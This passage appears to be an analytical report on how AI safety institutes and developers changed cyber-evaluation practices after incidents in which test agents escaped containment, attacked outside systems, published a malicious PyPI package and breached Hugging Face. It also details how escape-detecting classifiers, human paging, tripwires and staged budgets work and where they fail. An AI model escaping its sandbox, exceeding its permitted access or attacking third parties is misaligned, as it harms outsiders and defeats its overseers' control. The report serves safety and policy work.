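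In early July, AISI described an exercise in which frontier models searched its research platform for misconfigurations. Later that month, its agents misused an internet connection that AISI had set up on purpose. The fault was in an old judgement about risk, which a technical scan would not check. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a part of the guidance that might have helped. It calls for a structured risk assessment before each run, with no start or restart until the leadership is satisfied, which would at least make somebody review the old judgement.

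### Solvable tasks and invented names

AISI has promised additional checks that a task is correctly specified and that the agent can solve it in the intended way. For a small exercise, a person or a script can solve the task once before the model attempts it. This would have caught the prompts that prohibited access to a network the agent needed.

Confirming in advance that a task can be solved is much harder for the most informative tasks. Nobody knows whether some of the flaws in ExploitGym can be turned into a working attack. If OpenAI dropped the 198 tasks that no model has solved, a model that solved 500 tasks would go from 56% (500 of 898) to 71% (500 of 700) without having improved. The benchmark would also lose the tasks most likely to reveal a big step forward. AISI's Zero Energy range had no planted route, so AISI could not have confirmed an intended solution in advance. For tasks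 like these, it makes more sense to keep the task and use shorter runs, no shared services and closer monitoring.

Names are easier to deal with. Irregular's check missed a little-known real domain. Testers could register the fictional company's domain themselves, or use an ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can own it. The reserved ending is safer, but it also reveals to the model that it is in a test. Neither method prevents every coincidence, because no tester can check every word in a simulated company against every project on GitHub. AISI's agent chose its victim partly because a word in the project's name matched the theme of the range.

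### Watching a run and stopping it

AISI's alarm went off three days after the first unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs more than five hours after its alert of 19 July. Monitoring can shorten both delays, but only if alerts reach a person or system that can end the run.

Anthropic has given that power to a new classifier, which looks for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or that unexpectedly obtains internet access. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. It targets a narrower set of behaviors than a production classifier, which would also flag the permitted hacking. In principle, it can therefore protect outsiders with little effect on the score.

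OpenAI relies more on people. Its monitors examine the agents' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't prove within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In August, OpenAI was still working on a system to stop a test automatically when nobody answers.

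On 27 June, responders confirmed that agents were moving around the research network but let the test continue. This rule would probably have made them pause it, because the alert was clearly not false. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since more than three days passed between the first contact with a public website and the first leak from Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI is judging its own mistake in hindsight.

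Mythos 5's malicious package was on PyPI for roughly an hour, and 15 real systems ran it in that time. Only blocking works against an action like that, because even an hour can be too long.

Blocking can lower a model's score when runs are long. If a monitor wrongly blocks one harmless action in 10,000 and every block ends the run, it will cut short about 10% of runs with 1,000 actions and 63% of runs with 10,000. A model that would have solved 60% of the longer runs would score about 22%. Testers could avoid most of these losses by having the monitor pause the run until a person has reviewed it, but someone would have to be available day and night.

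None of these organisations has given figures here for how many dangerous actions its monitor misses. OpenAI says its systems currently catch every attempt to get around its security, according to TechCentral.ie, but the company can only count the attempts it knows about. It acknowledges that stronger models may find weaknesses it hasn't discovered. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers poorly understand, and warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

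The American guidance therefore recommends a shutdown policy for when the monitor fails as well as when it raises an alarm. It also suggests placing decoys that show when an agent has gone where it shouldn't. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires.

### Raising budgets and access in stages

A short test is safer than a long one but understates what the model can do. AISI found that the limit on computing power also affects how fast the leading models appear to improve. Testers who want to measure a model's full ability can't stop after two hours, but they can pause to check what the model is doing before they continue.

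A hypothetical test has 100 tasks, with one agent assigned to each. In the first stage, each agent gets two hours, and 60 solve their tasks. The other 40 get ten more hours, and 15 of them succeed. The last 25 could then get another 36 hours each. If every agent uses all its time, the three stages take 200, 400 and 900 hours. The last stage would take 60% of the total, all of it used by agents that had already failed for 12 hours, and it could raise the score by at most 25 points.

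Those are the agents most likely to look for a way around the task. A review before the last stage would let the testers remove impossible tasks and check whether any agent has started to explore outside its scope. It would delay the result by perhaps a day or two but need not lower the score, because the promising tasks would still get the full budget.

Testers can also do fewer runs. AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that keeps running a test while the results are uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise enough. If a model succeeds in its first ten attempts at a task, another 90 will add little information, and each is another chance for something to go wrong.

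Testers can widen access in the same way, from a sealed range to approved downloads and then to a simulated internet. OpenAI applies a version of this idea to a model's whole development. It requires a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. To write one for a hacking test, testers would have to explain why each barrier should hold against the particular model, which is harder than reusing last year's settings.

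### Terms with outside testers

Anthropic's incidents started with a misunderstanding about whether Irregular's machines had internet access. Written terms can prevent this if they name the person who checks the isolation and require the result before the test begins. Terms that only said the environment had no internet access would have repeated the false belief.

On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its terms for outside tests. The review was to cover how the company identifies high-risk tests, agrees on scope, and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It was also to set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop a test, and to clarify whom testers must notify after an incident. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about Sol's actions, and a fixed deadline would have forced an earlier, less complete warning. The earlier warning would usually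 be better for affected outsiders, who could change their passwords while the investigation continued.

Anthropic has imposed stricter requirements on its outside testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. OpenAI reported in August that Irregular was developing a white paper on containment and running hacking tests securely. If the paper is detailed, it could be more useful than a private agreement with one customer, because Irregular tests for several developers and the same fault affected all of them.

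Stricter terms could also make independent testing worse. In January, months before the incidents, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warned in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. They add that the European Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. A developer that wants less scrutiny could now cite safety to refuse testers the version without classifiers. The terms should therefore tie access to conditions testers can meet, such as passing an isolation check, and give them enough time to do so.

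No contract between a developer and a tester gives rights to the people an agent might attack. The American guidance partly addresses this by recommending that organisations share details of incidents with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, including near-misses that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. OpenAI's trouble with its package service in June would surely have qualified, and a report of it might have led other testers to check their own isolation a month earlier. But the guidance is voluntary, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) does not seek to impose requirements either. It offers to help industry develop practices that could later become formal standards.

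### Changes in place and changes announced

In August, AISI committed to making three changes before resuming its highest-risk tests: tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments. On 1 October, it reported that it had made all three, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluation work. It describes this as the first phase of a longer effort.

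OpenAI's August report is harder to interpret because it lists several unfinished tools under the heading "Changes made". The table separates the measures each organisation has reported as working from those it had only planned or started when it last described them.

| Organisation | Reported as in place | Planned or unfinished when last described |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring, reassessed test design | Later phases of its security work |
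| OpenAI | No live internet in frontier training; continuous attacks on its own containment; monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools | Automatic shutdown when staff don't answer; a tool to stop tests across the company; the review of terms with outside testers |
| Anthropic | The classifier that blocks escape attempts; hardened sandboxes; stricter requirements for outside testers | Better tools for investigating incidents |
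| Irregular | Faults corrected and safeguards added to the test environment | The white paper |

A measure can fail even when it is in place. On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI published its plan for layered network controls, one of its models reached the web through a misconfigured server. OpenAI suspended its main training activities for almost two weeks. Much of the plan was unfinished, so the incident doesn't prove that it was a bad plan, but it does show why announcing controls is weak evidence that they work.

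The best evidence that a measure works comes from experiments that compare behaviour with and without it. So far, these mainly support clear instructions from the operator, the production prompt and harness, and a working way to quit. OpenAI has also found flaws in its own containment by attacking it. The case for approved lists, live monitoring and stricter contracts is mostly that they would have interrupted known incidents. This is reasonable, particularly for network controls, because an agent with no route to a stranger's system can't attack it. But nobody yet knows how often these controls fail against the newest models.

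Safer conditions do seem compatible with high scores. AISI ran Zero Energy in November, after its changes, and GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded every time.

### What a pause costs

Stopping the tests is the surest way to prevent an accident. AISI halted its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks and its internal cyber tests briefly. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

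Measurements of hacking ability go out of date quickly. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete grows by about a third in two months. An institute that resumes testing after a two-month pause will find models noticeably more capable than those it last tested, and its containment has to be ready for them.

Models also reach the public in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, while AISI's pause was still in force. OpenAI and Irregular had tested the model, and AISI published its simulation of unrequested attacks that month. But AISI did not publish the result from its hardest range until December. The pause may have contributed to that delay, though the range took five months to build.

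Models can go untested because of restricted access as well as accidents. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In September, AISI wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The British minister for AI later confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI depends on voluntary agreements for this access, so making its tests safer does not guarantee that it will have models to test.

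Resuming too early is also risky. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, two days after it took the compromised package service offline, and an agent reached the open internet just after midnight. The American guidance would have required proof before a restart that the monitors, logs, approved lists and shutdown mechanisms all worked. Those checks might have taken OpenAI a few more days.

The developer controls the release date, so it decides whether a pause in testing leaves the public facing an unmeasured model. OpenAI reports that it has held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If a developer delays the release for as long as the tests are paused, the delay mainly hurts its own business and waiting customers. If it releases the model on schedule, defenders have to prepare for a model whose abilities nobody has properly measured.
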